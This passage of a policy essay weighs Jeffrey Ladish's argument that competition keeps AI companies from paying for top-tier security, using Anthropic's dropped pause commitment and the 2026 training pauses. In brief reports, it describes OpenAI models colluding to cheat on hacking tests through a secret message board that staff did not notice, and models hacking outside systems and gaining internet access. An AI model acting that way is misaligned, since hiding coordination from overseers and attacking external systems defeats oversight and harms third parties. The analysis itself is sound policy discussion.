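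Zuckerberg's reply gives no reason to think that later models will be equally harmless. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports tests on Llama 3 models of different sizes, in which the larger ones showed more dangerous capabilities once their safeguards were removed. This is some evidence for Ladish's prediction that removing safeguards will matter more as models improve. The tests do not show when a model will offer something that a determined person could not find online, which a red line for open-weight models would have to specify.

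### System cards, incident reports and outside evaluators

In his main public statements since 2025, Ladish has not assessed any particular system card, incident report or outside evaluator at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, though he may have done so elsewhere. His closest remark was in 2024, when he said developers should report closely on what they are doing.

A company can report only what it has noticed, as a 2026 case shows. During tests of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's models began to collude on how to cheat and set up a secret message board to share notes. OpenAI disclosed this itself, but its staff had not noticed for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

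## Whether competition lets companies keep their commitments

Ladish argued in his February 2024 talk that even a company that notices a danger and reports it honestly may not be able to afford the remedy. He was talking about SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, but the reasoning applies to any safety promise that is expensive to keep, including a promise to pause.

### Why a company might not pay for SL5

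Ladish relied on RAND's estimate that the research would take about five years, though he said he didn't know enough to judge it and would love somebody to prove it wrong. He also relied on his own guess that SL5 would cost about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of a larger company's AI division, but warned that he had no well-calibrated figure.

Ladish told Filan that strict security, besides costing money, makes it very difficult to get work done. Star researchers who earn millions of dollars a year and can work anywhere probably don't want to move to a guarded site in the desert. A company also can't simply buy SL5, because it has to find people who know how to build it.

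A company that accepts these costs has less to spend on improving its models. Suppose, for illustration, that companies A and B have equally good models and $9 billion a year each, and that SL5 costs $3 billion a year for five years.

| Who pays for SL5 | A has left over five years | B has left over five years | Whose weights a top state could steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $45 billion | $45 billion | A's or B's |
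| Only A | $30 billion | $45 billion | B's |
| Both | $30 billion | $30 billion | Probably neither's |

If only A pays, B spends 50% more than A on everything else. A then takes five years to spend as much on its models and products as B spends in three years and four months. The world is hardly any safer, because a spy who wants a model of that quality can steal B's. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which everyone would be better off if all paid, but each does better by leaving it to the others. He hoped that some companies would pay anyway, but expected that others would not.

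A also has little to gain from paying if a theft would mostly hurt other people. Ladish told Filan that OpenAI could lose the weights of GPT-4 and still be a very successful company. The thieves could launch a rival product, probably from somewhere like China or Russia, but OpenAI would keep its engineers and train the next model. Filan added that OpenAI would probably lose no revenue if the thief was North Korea, because North Korea would not have been a customer anyway. OpenAI had already suffered one embarrassing breach, in which people could see the titles of other users' chats, and Ladish thought it had not hurt the company's profits.

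Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state steals A's weights within five years, and that the theft would cost A $4 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion. SL5 would then save A $2 billion on average, much less than the $15 billion A would have to pay for it. It would save A and the rest of the world a combined $52 billion on average, so it would be well worth buying overall.

Two things have probably changed since 2024. Ladish was talking about GPT-4, and a company would lose much more if the stolen model could do the work of a research team, because the thief could then catch up quickly. AI companies' budgets have also grown enormously, while some SL5 costs, such as the research, don't grow with the budget, so SL5 may now cost well under a third. That would reduce A's disadvantage but not eliminate it.

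Ladish recognized that companies have reasons to protect themselves, since their weights are valuable property and most people who work there don't want a catastrophe. He thought these incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4. Anthropic's security team grew from two people to about 30, which fits this view. His argument about competition therefore applies to the last and most expensive steps.

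Ladish had already faced a small version of this problem as a customer. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023), he wrote that he planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and would give the same amount to charity, half to GovAI, which studies AI governance, and half to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He thought OpenAI was reckless to build and release such models before anyone understood them well enough. But he found them very useful, and thought it would be bad if the people most worried about AI refused to use them.

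One objection is that the donations don't cancel the harm. Ladish admitted that he had no principled reason for matching his subscription dollar for dollar. He also saw some merit in the argument that people should give where their money does the most good, whatever harm they have contributed to. His main defence was that a public, costly commitment shows others that you care about a shared problem, which makes it easier to work together to solve it. One commenter doubted that the subscriptions did harm, since steady income from customers might make OpenAI less reckless than venture capital would.

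### Why he wants governments and companies to work together

Ladish concluded that companies would not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. If a government made both A and B pay, A would no longer fall behind B. He called this a "hot take" and said he did not have a very clear plan.

He also thinks governments can do things companies can't, such as testing defences the way a hostile state would. Commercial testers are less skilled and have to obey the law, whereas a foreign state can plant spies among the staff or tamper with a supplier's software. Governments also have armed guards, which matter because good network security doesn't help if somebody can walk into the data centre and take the hard drives. And they have experience screening staff for spies, while employment law limits what a company may ask applicants.

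But he thought it would be "a recipe for disaster" to hand the whole problem to the government, which has often failed to protect its own secrets. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including applications for security clearances. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, but some of its officers were posing as diplomats, and China could identify them by looking for diplomats who were missing from the stolen files. Ladish also thought that most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which pay more and have less bureaucracy. AI companies understand their own systems best and could use them for defence.

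Ladish wants a partnership, but he left its form open. It might mean partial nationalisation, or the government might only secure the data centres. He saw a strong argument for having fewer AI projects, since attackers can target the weakest one. He was also "quite worried" about a government having sole control of one of the most powerful technologies ever, and wanted ways to hold the government accountable, but didn't say what they would be.

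Ladish makes a better case for compulsory rules than for centralisation. A rule that applies to every company would solve the problem of competition without merging any of them. Merging them would create the concentration of power he fears. It would also put more secrets in one place, and the personnel records were so valuable because they did the same.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They note that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI, and argue that the same market incentives then co-opted the founders too.

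### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Ladish's argument was about security, but two years later Anthropic used very similar reasoning about pausing. In its 2024 rules, Anthropic affirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others kept developing AI with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

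Besides the industry-wide recommendations and the roadmap, Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead in a dangerous situation largely by the risks from other companies' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could greatly speed up AI research:

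- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

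In the first situation Anthropic can wait without falling behind, and in the second its rivals have accepted burdens too. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case Ladish worried about.

GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. Ladish had predicted that the incentives would run out close to that point.

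Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would be capable enough for the old rules to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company just as much. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would see an opportunity and nobody else would take the pause as a warning.

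One reason was that the tests were so unclear. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a similar gap at the next threshold, so a company that paused as soon as it became worried would seem to be raising a false alarm.

He also thought the old promise distorted the tests. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to pause or slow down, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure. This is a good argument against relying on a company to judge its own models, but it is at least as good an argument for outside judges as for weaker promises.

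Karnofsky believes some companies wouldn't want to stop racing even if the others did, so he doesn't think the race is mainly a failure to coordinate. If he's right, the situation is worse than a tragedy of the commons and voluntary agreements would fail too, which strengthens Ladish's case for compulsory rules.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Habryka replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

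In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an exception in the old policy. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had already reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones and Anthropic added little to the risk. It also had to admit the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz argues that the new policy allows Anthropic to go first. He was glad that Anthropic admitted this before it had to break the old rule. But he thought that people had relied on the promise, that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other, and that Anthropic could now use a worse rival to excuse almost any risk.

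A commenter on his essay also answered the worry about crying wolf, arguing that as its models neared the thresholds, Anthropic could have told the public that the models might be dangerous and that nobody, including its rivals, could tell for sure. The commenter thought Anthropic could hardly complain about the lack of consensus when it had never taken a public step that required sacrifice to create one.

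Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic broke a promise in substance, even though it had always reserved the right to revise its rules. The change also supports Ladish's argument, since a company founded by people worried about AI safety decided that it could not commit to an expensive precaution alone. But it is only a partial test of that argument, because no rival had yet forced Anthropic to choose, and Karnofsky says the main reason was to fix a badly designed policy. The company put more weight on competition. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure.

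### The pauses of 2026

That summer, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed down, a step that Ladish's argument makes look unlikely. It cited the attack on Hugging Face by its own models and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. That isn't far below Ladish's third, but the system covered only the riskiest work.

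Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI was accepting a delay that a close rival was not. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some of its own training about two weeks later, after its models had also hacked outside systems. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

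These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the incentive argument, in which no company ever slows down unless its rivals do, but they are only weak evidence against Ladish's own version. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, while a third of a company's budget for five years equals 20 months of spending. Both companies also acted after their own models had caused embarrassing incidents, when much of the harm was falling on the companies themselves. OpenAI also may not have felt entirely free to carry on, because California law now holds it to its own rules for "Critical" models.

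Company leaders have begun to describe their position much as Ladish did. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. Within days, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

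Such calls are easy to make, and a company may gain if its rivals listen and it does not. On the same weekend that Pachocki urged restraint, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research. But Amodei had already asked for rules that would bind his own company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that "the only solution is legislation".

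Many employees agree that they need outside help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 people, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. The request goes beyond the security partnership Ladish proposed in his talk, but it is close to what he told Filan two months later. He said that with so many developers moving so fast, people had to coordinate on when they wanted AGI and how much risk they would accept, "as the United States, or as the world".
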